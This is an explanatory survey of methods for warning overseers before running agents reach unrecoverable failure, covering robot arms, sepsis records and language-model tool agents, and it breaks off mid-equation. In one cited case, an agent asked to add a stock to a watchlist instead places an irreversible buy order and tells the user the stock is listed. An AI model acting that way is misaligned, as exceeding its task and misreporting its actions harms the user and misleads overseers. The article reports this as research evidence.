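# Early Warning of Irreversible Failure in Running Agents: Risk Estimates, Lead Time and Intervention

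## Background: unrecoverable states and the time left to act

Early warning of irreversible failure means recognising that a running agent is heading for a failure that will soon be impossible to prevent, and raising an alarm while someone can still prevent it. Researchers work on this problem in robotics, intensive-care medicine, and the study of language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model calls tools, edits files and changes records over many steps. In all three fields, they train a risk estimate, which is a score for how likely the run so far is to end in failure, and add a rule that decides when the score triggers an alarm. For example, the rule may trigger an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for several steps in a row.

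An agent acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation and picks an action, and the state of the world changes. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. When a hospital team treats a patient, the treatments are the actions, the patient's condition is the state, and the policy is the mix of guidelines and habit the team follows. A run, or trajectory, is the sequence of states, observations and actions in one execution. Chance affects how a run ends, because the world responds unpredictably (a gripper slips, a drug fails to raise the blood pressure) and many policies draw their actions at random from a set of likely ones. Two runs of the same policy from the same starting state can therefore end differently, and for most of a run we can at best give a probability for how it will end.

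The overseer is the person or system that receives the alarm and can stop, correct or take over the run. It could be a nurse, an operator beside an emergency stop, or a program that holds back a payment until somebody has looked at it. Early warning is harder than plain prediction because the overseer needs time to act. A failure can become unavoidable long before it becomes visible, and an alarm raised between those two moments is correct but too late to prevent the failure.

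### The order of events in a failed run

For example, a robot arm might carry a box on a flat tray, moving as fast as its joints allow. The first sign of failure is that the box begins to slide a little. The risk estimate then crosses its threshold and raises the alarm. The controller slows the arm, and the slowing takes effect after a short delay. Without that response, the box would have passed a point of no return, after which even an emergency stop could not keep it on the tray, and the failure would have become visible a little later, when the box fell. The overseer prevents the failure only if the response takes effect before the point of no return.

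*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of the last two of these instants on a real robot arm. The researchers repeated the same movement, triggered the emergency stop at different times, and recorded the latest stop that still saved the load. They count any alarm after this instant as a false positive, even if the load does fall. This is strict, but sensible if the alarm is meant to save the load. In one run the load fell about 0.86 seconds into a planned 1.2-second movement, which leaves a human hardly any time to respond, so the researchers used the risk score to slow the joints directly. The arm then finished safely in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

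Longer tasks go wrong more gradually. In the typical failure described in *AEGIS* (2026), one mistimed grasp takes the arm into a situation unlike those it was trained on, the next action compounds the error, and within a few steps the run is unrecoverable. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of failures in simulation in *RESCUE*. They saved the complete state of the simulated robot and its policy every few steps, then restarted from the saved states to see whether success was still possible. Of 66 failed runs in one set, only 14 ever gave the policy a fair chance of succeeding by carrying on. In those 14, the last point at which it had that chance came at a median of step 44 out of 220. Where the robot later dropped the object, the drop came a median of 34 steps after that point, so waiting for the drop would have delayed intervention well beyond it.

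In intensive care, the gap can be hours long. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) analysed hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Using learned estimates, they flagged 2.7% of the patients who died as already beyond saving up to 48 hours before the recorded death, and wrongly flagged 0.2% of survivors. No experiment has confirmed these flags, because doctors can't return a patient to an earlier state and try another drug. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating the flags as certain.

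Sometimes a software agent's error is irreversible as soon as it is made, which leaves no time to intervene. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) examined 30 recorded runs in which a language-model agent had made an error while using tools, and checked at each state whether any permitted sequence of calls could still correct it. In nine runs, the study could identify exactly when repair became impossible, and in all nine it was at the erroneous action itself. Repair remained possible to the end in 14 others, and the study could not settle the remaining seven. In one of the nine, a user wanted a company's stock on a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order to buy a share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The trading system can mark an order as cancelled but cannot delete it. To prevent this kind of error, an alarm must come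 before the action executes.

The share order also shows that whether an agent can recover depends on what counts as success. Dokme and colleagues required the order book to return to exactly its earlier state. For a user who would accept a cancelled order, the agent could still recover.

The requirement on the alarm fits in one line. Let the alarm come at time *t*(alarm), let the response need a delay *d* before it changes the course of the run, and let *t*(no return) be the point of no return. The overseer can prevent the failure only if

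*t*(alarm) + *d* < *t*(no return).

An alarm that meets this condition is actionable. The delay *d* covers everything between the alarm and its effect: noticing it, working out what is wrong, choosing a response, and waiting for a moving arm to slow down or a drug to act. Process engineers use the same calculation. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining-industry magazine PTQ, defines the time available to an automatic safety function as the interval between the trip point and the failure condition, and requires the function to act before the plant reaches its design limit. Refinery designers know that limit in advance, but for a robot or a software agent somebody has to estimate it, usually by restarting runs from saved states as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did.

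The inequality is also why a lead time, the interval between the alarm and some later event, means very little unless that event is named. An alarm forty steps before the visible failure may come ten steps before the point of no return or thirty steps after it.

### Dead ends, rescue states and recoverability

Fatemi and colleagues define terminal states as those in which a run ends, either well or badly. In their hospital data, these are discharge from intensive care and death. A dead end is a state from which the bad ending follows with probability one, no matter which treatments follow. A rescue state is a state from which the good ending is reachable with probability one, meaning that at every later step at least one treatment leads to another rescue state or to the good ending.

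A patient in a rescue state can still die, because someone has to find the treatment that keeps the patient safe and keep giving it, whereas a patient in a dead end will die whatever treatment is given. Death itself is not a dead end here, since the dead end comes earlier and may last a long time. Fatemi and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world called Life-Gate, in which an agent that has entered the dead-end region may wander for a random number of steps before it reaches the gate that ends the run. The agent keeps choosing actions during those steps, but they cannot change the outcome.

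Most states are neither dead ends nor rescue states, and both definitions cover every possible choice of future actions, which is usually too many to check. Recoverability is easier to work with because it depends on a single stated policy. The recoverability of state s under policy π, written R(s, π), is the probability that a run still succeeds from s when it follows π. A state is a dead end if R(s, π) is zero for every policy, and a rescue state if R(s, π) is one for at least one policy. Low recoverability under the current policy does not imply that a state is a dead end or a rescue state. For example, a state can have a recoverability of 0.02 under a poor policy and still be a rescue state because a better policy would always succeed from it.

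The point of no return in a particular failed run is the step after which recoverability stays at or near zero. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) study vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They place the point of no return at the earliest tested moment after which every estimate of recoverability is 0.1 or lower. A single low estimate is not enough, because recoverability can fall and rise again. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues re-tested 20 failed runs with many more restarts, the chance of success with a scripted recovery manoeuvre both rose and fell over time in eight of them. They found no such reversals when the policy simply carried on.

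"Recoverability" also has another meaning in software engineering. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses it for a system's ability to choose a sound saved state and a permitted action from which an interrupted agent may resume, or to refuse to resume. This is an ability of the software around the agent, whereas R(s, π) is a probability. The paper is still relevant to the overseer's response, because retrying a call that may already have taken effect can carry out the same external operation twice.

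### Three meanings of "unrecoverable"

In the strictest sense, an unrecoverable state is one in which no action can help. In robotics, *Inevitable collision states* defines a version of this for crashes as a state from which the system eventually hits an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows, given the dynamics of both the system and the obstacles. According to *The region of inevitable collision*, a textbook passage on motion planning, the region of such states grows with the square of the speed, so a vehicle at a given spot on a road may be safe at walking pace but unable to avoid a collision at high speed. The same passage describes a car that has driven into a blind alley and cannot reverse, but can avoid a collision forever by standing still. The car's state is therefore unrecoverable if failure means never reaching its destination, but not if failure means a crash.

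Proving that no action can help is hard outside textbook problems. Dokme and colleagues tried to determine whether each of 129 errors by software agents could be fixed. They executed a working fix for 57 and proved from the environment's code that 15 had none. The other 57 remained unknown, because failing to find a fix does not prove that none exists.

Far more often, "unrecoverable" means that this policy will not recover. Of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix, 12 went uncorrected in every run by every model that Dokme and colleagues tried, even with repair guidance. Rogers and colleagues say their estimate measures recoverability for one policy rather than physical recoverability. In one of their cases, the policy was in its normal mode, always taking the most likely action, and had jammed the arm against the roof of a microwave. When the same network drew its actions at random, it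 occasionally shook the arm free. Deadlines can also prevent recovery. In their tests, restarted runs succeeded 18 to 23% of the time with 200 steps left and 0.2% of the time with fewer than 100 left, largely because time ran out.

In the third sense, only outside help can undo what has happened. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off the table. The arm cannot reach the floor, but a person can easily put the object back. The paper defines a state as reversible if it lies in the same connected component as the starting states, which means roughly that the agent can travel between them by its own actions. Once a run enters an irreversible state, every later state is also irreversible until somebody steps in. This is not guaranteed when recoverability is defined under a single policy.

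These senses call for different responses. If only the policy is at fault, another controller can take over. If the object is on the floor, a person has to pick it up. If nothing can help, the overseer can only limit the damage or end the run to save time. The deadline in the inequality therefore depends on both the state and the response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared two responses to the same 66 failures: let the policy carry on, or run a short script that freezes the arm, lowers and releases whatever the gripper holds, backs away and then returns control to the policy. When the only option was to carry on, 14 of the runs were recoverable at some point. With the script as a second option, 34 were. In the 13 failures where both responses had worked at some point, the last moment at which the script worked came a median of 40 steps later. An alarm could thus be too late for one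 response and early enough for the other. With a deliberately weakened policy, however, the script made fewer runs recoverable than carrying on did.

### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

The detection rate is the share of failed runs that trigger the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that do. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. Researchers usually compare risk estimates by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counted as half. Chance-level ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

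The share of alarms that are false depends on how common failures are, as well as on the false-alarm rate. In one test by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, about 13.7% of runs failed, and a simple monitor caught 87.9% of the failures while flagging 7.25% of the successes. At those rates, roughly one alarm in three is false.

None of these measures includes the point of no return. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes flagging a run that will end in failure, as early as possible, from finding the step at which the policy fails. A detector can do well at flagging by using evidence that arrives too late to matter. Every failed run in the RESCUE experiments hit the 220-step time limit, while successful runs ended sooner, so a score that only counted elapsed steps reached an AUROC of 1.000.

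Rogers and colleagues found that their best predictor had an AUROC of 0.81 over all moments of their test runs, but 0.71 when they excluded the moments after failing runs had passed the point of no return. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the alarm came before that point in 88% of failures, but it also sounded in 64% of successful runs. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced the false-alarm rate to 14%, but the share of failures flagged before the point of no return fell to 33%. The median lead time of the alarms that came before that point also fell, from 190 steps to 70. These figures slightly overstate how useful the alarm is, because they assume that the overseer responds instantly, and each step of delay makes more of the alarms too late.

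### A worked example

A small model makes the effect of delay exact. Put seven states in a row:

F – D1 – D2 – S1 – S2 – S3 – G

G is success and F is failure. From S1, S2 or S3, each step moves the run one place towards G with probability 0.6 and one place towards F with probability 0.4. D2 and D1 are dead ends, because the run always goes from D2 to D1 and from D1 to F. Entering D2 is therefore the point of no return, two steps before the visible failure at F.

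Let f1, f2 and f3 be the probabilities of eventual failure from S1, S2 and S3. Each follows from what can happen in the next step:

- f1 = 0.4 + 0.6 × f2
- f2 = 0.4 × f1 + 0.6 × f3
- f3 = 0.4 × f2

Substituting the third equation into the second gives f2 = 0.526 × f1, and substituting that into the first gives f1 = 0.585, so f2 = 0.308 and f3 = 0.123. A perfect risk estimate would match these values, and recoverability is one minus each of them.

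If every run starts at S2 and an alarm sounds the first time it reaches S1, the detection rate is 100%, because no run can enter the corridor without passing through S1. A run reaches S1 before G with probability 0.526 and succeeds from S1 with probability 0.415, so 21.9% of all runs trigger the alarm but still succeed. Since 69.2% of all runs succeed, the false-alarm rate is 0.219 / 0.692, or 31.6%.

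The alarm's detection is respectable, since it goes off in every failing run and in fewer than a third of the successful ones, but its timing is much worse. Of the runs that fail after reaching S1, 68.4% (0.4 / 0.585) step straight into D2. In those runs the alarm comes three steps before F but only one step before D2. An overseer who needs two steps to respond would seem to have a step to spare, counting to F, but would act when the run is already in the corridor. The other 31.6% of failing runs first move back to S2 and return to S1 later. The alarm then comes at least three steps before D2, so these are the only failing runs in which the same overseer can act in time.

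Out of 1,000 runs, the alarm sounds in about 526. About 219 of those runs would have succeeded without help, about 210 are failures that the overseer reaches too late, and 97 are failures that the overseer can still prevent. The median lead time from alarm to D2 over all failing runs is one step. The mean is 2.2 steps, which is more than the overseer needs, but it is misleading because a minority of runs move among the S states for a long time and pull it up.

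The AUROC also misleads, because it can improve without giving anyone more chance to act. If each run is scored by the highest failure probability it reaches before D2, every failing run scores 0.585, as do 31.6% of the successful runs. The other successful runs score 0.308, and the AUROC is 0.84. Including steps in the corridor, where nobody can do anything, raises every failing run's score to 1 and makes the AUROC perfect.

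An earlier alarm helps only up to a point. Even an alarm that sounds at the first step of every run, with a false-alarm rate of 100%, is in time for only 48% of failures. The other 52% of failing runs go directly from S2 to S1 to D2 and enter the corridor just as the two-step response takes effect. The only ways to improve on this are a faster response or a policy that stays further from the corridor.

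A different action at S1 changes the picture more than a better alarm does. Add a "retreat" that moves the run from S1 back to S2 without fail. An agent that always retreats at S1 never enters the corridor and sooner or later reaches G, so S1 becomes a rescue state in the sense of Fatemi and colleagues, although its failure probability under the old policy is still 0.585. A more realistic retreat might work nine times in ten and drop the run into D2 the tenth time. The first equation then becomes f1 = 0.1 + 0.9 × f2, and the risks fall by about two thirds:

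| State | Failure probability, old policy | Failure probability, retreating at S1 |
|---|---|---|
| S3 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| S2 | 0.308 | 0.100 |
| S1 | 0.585 | 0.190 |
| D2 and D1 | 1 | 1 |

The table shows what a high score alone does not, that S1 is risky because of what the policy does there, while D2 is lost whatever anyone does. A risk estimate trained on runs of the old policy would still be 0.585 at S1 after the retreat became available. That is a correct forecast for the old policy and a good reason to retreat, but an overseer who read it as "probably lost already" would give up on a run that a single action can usually save.

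*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a similar retreat for robots. When a detector predicts failure, a controller moves the arm back towards an earlier position and lets the unchanged policy try again. This reduced failure rates by 19 to 48% on LIBERO-Long, a set of longer simulated manipulation tasks. The second attempt may go better because the arm returns only approximately to where it was, because the scene has changed in the meantime, or because the policy draws different actions. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

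## Value functions that estimate the risk of entering a dead end

The failure probabilities in the seven-state corridor came from equations that relate the risk in each state to the risk one step later. Nobody can write such equations for a real robot or patient, because the chances of moving between states are unknown, but a program can learn approximate solutions from recorded steps. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its choices through rewards and penalties. A value function gives the total reward expected from a state onwards, and the Bellman equation relates that value to the value of the next state. If the only reward is a signal that marks failure, the value measures the risk of failure.

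### The safety critic

The simplest such measure is the safety critic, usually a neural network, which scores an action a in a state s:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and E is the average over random outcomes. The discount γ is between 0 and 1. A failure state scores 1, and any other state scores γ times the average score one step later.

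Training begins with arbitrary scores. For each recorded step, the program calculates the right-hand side from the current scores and moves the left-hand side towards it. Early in training, only the states just before a failure score higher. Further passes raise the scores of the states leading up to them, one step at a time. Training this way also combines information from different runs. If a successful run went through a state from which several other runs failed, the steps leading up to that state get a higher score too. A predictor trained directly on outcomes would use that run only as an example of success.

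The idea predates its use with neural networks. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) defined a policy's risk as its probability of entering an error state, and learned that risk as a second value function alongside the usual one. They used it to control a tank with unpredictable inflows that feeds a distillation column.

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) used the equation above to train a neural network, the critic, to estimate risk. Their training data included actions from early, nearly random policies, which made even cautious actions look dangerous because reckless ones followed. They therefore trained the critic on runs of a policy that already rejected any action the critic scored above a threshold. The resulting score estimates the risk under that restricted policy and can be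 wrong for any other.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the critic to trigger an automatic intervention. A task policy proposes an action, and if the critic scores it above a threshold, a separate recovery policy, trained to lower the score, acts instead. Both the critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded data that includes failures. For a simulated task of pulling a block out of a cluster without toppling the others, this data consisted of 20,000 steps, of which 363 contained a failure. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to failures during learning was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method.

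### How the discount limits the warning

With a discount factor of γ, a failure that is certain to happen in n steps scores γⁿ. If it is 20 steps away, it scores 0.36 at γ = 0.95 and 0.01 at γ = 0.8. Srinivasan and colleagues say the discount is meant to limit how far back the failure signal travels. But it also combines probability and time in one number, so a score of 0.36 at γ = 0.95 may mean a certain failure 20 steps away or a much less likely one that is close.

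Without discounting, the two dead ends in the corridor, D2 and D1, score 1, and the last recoverable state, S1, scores 0.585. At γ = 0.8, D1 scores 0.80, D2 scores 0.64 and S1 scores 0.25. Discounting therefore delays an alarm with a threshold of 0.3 until D2, after the point of no return.

Those settings are realistic, since Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ = 0.8 with a threshold of 0.3 in one navigation task. Across all their tasks, the tuned discounts ranged from 0.5 to 0.85 and the thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35. With these pairs, the risk estimate crosses the threshold only two to eight steps before a failure, even when the failure is certain. That may be enough for a small robot to steer away from a wall, but it is far too little for a person who has to work out what is going wrong.

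It may also explain a result that Thananjeyan and colleagues interpret more favourably. The recovery policy was already in control in 95 to 98% of failures in the block task and 83 to 86% in the maze task. They call this encouraging, because the critic had predicted the failure and the agent could have called a human supervisor instead. But their count doesn't separate failures caused by a late alarm from those caused by a weak recovery policy, and at the block task's settings, a failure that is certain to happen triggers the alarm at most four to six steps ahead. On the physical robot, none of the obstacle-avoidance failures came after the recovery policy had taken over, so the critic missed them.

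With γ = 1, the critic's score would be the probability of failing under the policy. Researchers avoid that setting partly because, with γ below 1, each update multiplies the remaining error by at most γ (a contraction), so the scores converge to the same values wherever they start. The other reason is that when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised γ too far, high scores spread over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

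Learned risk scores can also be too low, particularly for actions that are rare in the data. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a training term that raises the scores of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions already in the data, so an untried action counts as risky until there is evidence about it. If an action's score is above the threshold, the agent draws another, up to 100 times. This method cut failures during learning by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. The paper also proves an upper bound on each new policy's failure probability, but one term in the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the policy changes very little at each update.

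### Margins and reachability

Control engineers reached a similar equation from another direction. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis starts from a margin ℓ(s), a number that is positive while the state is acceptable and negative in failure, such as a car's distance from an obstacle. The value of a state is

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

V is the smallest margin the run will ever reach if the agent acts as well as it can from now on. Because V takes the maximum over actions, a negative value means that every choice of actions ends in failure, which is a dead end in the strict sense. A safety critic cannot establish this because it averages over what one policy does. A margin also records near misses, whereas a failure mark stays at 0 until the run fails.

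This approach requires someone to supply the margin and a model of how the environment changes. Randomness also makes the value harder to interpret. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the problem as a game against a worst-case disturbance, so a negative value means that bad luck could force a failure, not that failure is certain.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learned both the margin and the model. In their main example, a robot arm picks up an open bag of sweets. If the arm yanks the bottom of the bag too fast, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, although the camera shows nothing wrong yet. They trained a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how each action changes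 that list. Because nobody can write a distance formula for this kind of failure, they then trained a classifier on images of spills and non-spills to serve as the margin. They solved the reachability equation using the world model's predictions, so the robot did not have to cause more spills to learn. When V falls below zero, a safety policy overrides the arm.

The learned monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no missed and no false detections. The filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with an unprotected policy trained by imitation. On the real arm, the filter corrected a human operator's movements when they would have led to a spill. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the assurance holds only within the robot's representation of the world. In one simulated driving task, they ended each imagined run after 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, to stop the predictions drifting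 too far from the data.

Later filters of this kind relax assumptions made by the first. In *AnySafe* (2025), while the robot is running, the user can show the filter an image of what to avoid, and the filter treats sufficiently similar latent states as failures. A more dangerous weakness is that a world model can wrongly predict a harmless future in unfamiliar scenes, which makes the safety estimate too optimistic. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses this weakness, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) also addresses wrong predictions.

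### Dead-end discovery

Fatemi and colleagues designed dead-end discovery for settings like hospitals, which have no patient simulator or margin function for death and can't experiment with risky treatments. The method uses only existing records and looks for treatments to avoid rather than the best one, which would take far more data to find.

They set up two learning problems on the same records. The first gives a reward of −1 for a step that ends in death, the second gives +1 for a step that ends in recovery, and both give 0 for every other step. Neither uses a discount, which is unnecessary because every stay in intensive care ends in either death or recovery.

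In the first problem, a run that ends in death earns −1 in total, however long it lasts, and any other run earns 0. A policy's average return is therefore the negative of its probability of death. The optimal value Q_D(s, a) is the best average return achievable after treatment a in state s, so −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest possible probability of death after that treatment, given ideal treatment at every later step. This probability is the sum of the chances that the treatment leads straight to death, that it leads to a dead end, and that the patient reaches some other state but dies later despite the best care. A state is a dead end exactly when Q_D is −1 for every treatment.

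By the same reasoning, the optimal value in the second problem, Q_R(s, a), is the largest possible probability of recovery. If every run ends in death or recovery, Q_R equals 1 + Q_D and adds no information. But the networks that estimate these values are imperfect, so comparing two separately trained estimates can reveal errors.

Fatemi and colleagues then ask how often a policy may choose a risky treatment. Their security condition requires that if a treatment leads to death or a dead end at the next step with probability λ or more, the policy picks it with probability at most 1 − λ. A treatment with an 80% chance of doing so should be chosen no more than 20% of the time. Nobody knows these probabilities directly, but a policy π meets the condition if it obeys

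π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

−Q_D includes the chance of immediate death or a dead end, so it is at least that large, and 1 + Q_D is therefore at most 1 − λ.

In the corridor with a reliable retreat at S1, retreating has Q_D = 0 because an agent that always retreats never fails. Carrying on has Q_D = −0.4 because it has a 0.4 chance of leading straight into D2. The agent may therefore retreat as often as it likes but carry on at most 60% of the time. In D2, the permitted probability of every action is zero. No policy can satisfy this, since it must choose some action, so the rule can guide an agent away from dead ends but can't guide one already inside.

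In theory, a threshold slightly above −1 separates dead ends from all other states, but learned values are never exactly −1. Fatemi and colleagues chose looser thresholds by looking at the records. A red flag requires Q_D at or below −0.25 and Q_R at or below 0.75. A yellow flag uses −0.15 and 0.85. They flag a patient's state, rather than a single treatment, using the median value over all available treatments. A dead end is defined by the value of the best treatment, but the highest of many noisy estimates is often the one with the largest error.

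With these choices, a red flag means a risk of about 25% on the method's own scale after a middling treatment, which is far from certain death after any treatment. Up to 12 of the 25 available treatments could look better than the threshold while the patient's state still gets a red flag.

### The test on sepsis patients

The records came from 19,611 patients with sepsis at one Boston hospital, of whom 17,730 survived and 1,881 died. Each four-hour step contained 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). One network compressed each patient's history into a state, and two more estimated Q_D and Q_R. Fatemi and colleagues held out 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors for testing.

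The table gives the share of these patients whose state had a flag at a given time before the end of the record. The yellow figures exclude patients with a red flag.

| Hours before the end | Red, non-survivors | Red, survivors | Yellow, non-survivors | Yellow, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
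| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 17.1% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 17.6% | 1.5% |

Red flags are rare in survivors and become steadily more common in patients who are about to die. Individual treatments follow the same pattern. At 24 hours, 12.2% of treatments given to non-survivors had a red flag, compared with 0.6% of those given to survivors. Persistent flags distinguish the groups even more clearly, since only 0.5% of survivors ever had a red flag that lasted more than eight hours.

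However, the detection rate is low. Four hours before the end, about 60% of the patients who died had no flag of either colour. The 2.7% at 48 hours represents at most seven people.

The false-positive rates also understate how many false alarms a nurse would see, because each rate refers to a single moment, and a monitor that runs throughout a stay has many chances to raise a false alarm. Fatemi and colleagues picked out the test patients whose first flag, red or yellow, had at least 24 hours of records before it and 16 hours after it. Of these patients, 77 survived and 74 died. A first flag in the middle of a stay was therefore about as likely to concern a patient who survived as one who died, which hints at how much the repeated chances for false alarms matter.

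Flagging patients who survive isn't necessarily a fault in a warning system. Survivors and patients who died had similar scores before the flag and diverged only afterwards. Doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors at about the time the scores began to fall, four to eight hours before the flag, so some survivors may have been in real danger and responded to treatment. If so, they could still be saved when they were first flagged, and a first flag cannot be evidence of a dead end.

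### Were the flagged patients beyond saving?

Hospital records contain only the sequence of treatments that the doctors chose. For any other sequence, the network extrapolates from patients who seem similar, and Fatemi and colleagues accept that some of this extrapolation is probably wrong. Doctors also give the strongest treatment to the patients they are most worried about, often for reasons that the 44 measurements don't capture. A network can then learn that high doses of vasopressors lead to death when the underlying condition led to both. The two groups were similar before the first flag, but only in what the hospital measured, so their similarity does not rule out this error.

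A second problem is the definition of "death" in the data. Fatemi and colleagues define it as the last recorded point for a patient who did not survive, which may come hours or days before biological death. This includes cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. The notes they print for three patients who died all mention a possible move to comfort care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure. In one case, the family asked for comfort care eight hours after the last note, and the patient died shortly afterwards. In another, staff planned to remove the breathing tube and give only comfort care.

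Withdrawing care makes death nearly certain, but that decision isn't among the 25 treatments. The network may therefore be partly predicting when doctors and families give up hope. They may well be right to give up, but because their judgement enters the data as an outcome, the data can't be used to test it. If a hospital used the flags to help decide when to stop treatment, the resulting deaths would appear to confirm the flags. Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use the method to deny a patient treatment. They had not tested it at a second hospital or asked clinicians to review the treatments it advised against.

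The evidence links a rising score to a rising chance of death under the care this hospital gave. The score can draw attention to patients who are deteriorating, but it doesn't identify when death becomes unavoidable.

### Worst-case averages

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that using averages makes dead-end discovery too optimistic. Their version estimates the distribution of returns for each treatment and takes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share α of outcomes (the worst tenth when α = 0.1). They also add a penalty during training that lowers the value of actions missing from the data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the same tool with the sign reversed.

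One experiment in the Life-Gate grid world ran two deliberately poor policies 10,000 times with random variation and counted the steps between the alarm and the dead-end region. This count measures the lead time to the point of no return, which is possible in a grid world because the researchers know where the dead ends are. The new alarm came about three steps earlier on average than the older one.

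The test on hospital data could measure only the time to death. It used a newer set of 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died, with data in hourly steps. The new method raised its first flag about 10 hours earlier on average than the original method, and the AUROC for distinguishing patients who died from survivors rose from 0.66 to 0.79.

It is less clear that worst-case averaging caused the earlier alarms. Without a discount, a run's return is either −1 or 0, so its distribution depends only on the probability of death, p. The average of the worst tenth of returns (the CVaR) is −1 when p is at least 10%, and −10p below that. An exact CVaR therefore magnifies small risks but contains no information that p lacks. In the grid world, the alarm thresholds were −0.5 for the new method and −0.15 for the old one. With exact values, these correspond to a 5% and a 15% risk of failure, and an alarm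 set at 5% will come sooner. In the hospital data, the new method's alarms came earlier by about the same number of hours for survivors as for non-survivors, as a more sensitive threshold would also produce.

However, a threshold cannot explain the higher AUROC. Killian and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The training penalty alone raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77, as did the distribution alone, and both together raised it to 0.79. Either change alone gave most of the improvement, so it probably comes from better-trained networks. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments, and the problem of withdrawn care remains.

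### Asking which states are reversible

While a robot is learning, a person can look at a state and judge whether the robot could get out of it, which is evidence that hospital records lack. PAINT, an algorithm by Xie and colleagues, relies on these judgments but needs few of them. An irreversible state stays irreversible until somebody helps, so each run has at most one boundary between reversible and irreversible states. A person first labels the middle state of the run. If it is reversible, the boundary lies later, and otherwise it lies at that state or earlier. Repeating this on the remaining half locates the boundary in a 100,000-step run with about 17 labels. In a maze task, PAINT needed an average of 3,260 labels from a person to classify 200,000 states, whereas earlier methods needed a label for every state.

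The labels change the target that the agent's value function learns. If an action leads to a reversible state, the target is the usual one, the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. If it leads to an irreversible state, the target is the constant

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest reward in the task and ε is a small extra penalty. The constant is what an agent would earn if it received slightly less than the worst reward at every step for ever. Ordinary training would have to pass this bad news back through a long series of stuck states. Here it applies in full at the step that crosses the boundary, so the length of time before any visible failure doesn't matter.

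A classifier trained on the same labels calls for help when its estimated probability that the current state is reversible falls below 0.5. This alarm is meant to sound after the agent has got stuck, so that a person can reset the scene. The changed value function handles prevention. In the tests, the agent asked for 80 resets while learning to move a mug around a table and 124 while learning to insert a peg, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. A simulated running robot that could fall on its back needed about 750 resets, about as many as a version that received a correct label at every step.

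Binary search assumes a single boundary between reversible and irreversible states. That holds for a mug on the floor, but recoverability under a fixed policy can drop more than once, so the search could stop at the wrong drop. The classifier was also overcautious in the maze, where it marked everything off the route to the goal as irreversible. This didn't harm the agent, which had no reason to go there, but it would have given an overseer false alarms. Xie and colleagues also note that thousands of labels are still a lot to ask of a person.

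### Separating stability from foresight

Work in 2026 has returned to the discount, particularly in reachability analysis, where it does more damage than the simple fading of a score. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* credits Fisac and colleagues with the usual fix, from 2019, for the fact that the undiscounted reachability equation is not a contraction. The fix mixes the current margin into the value:

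V(s) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

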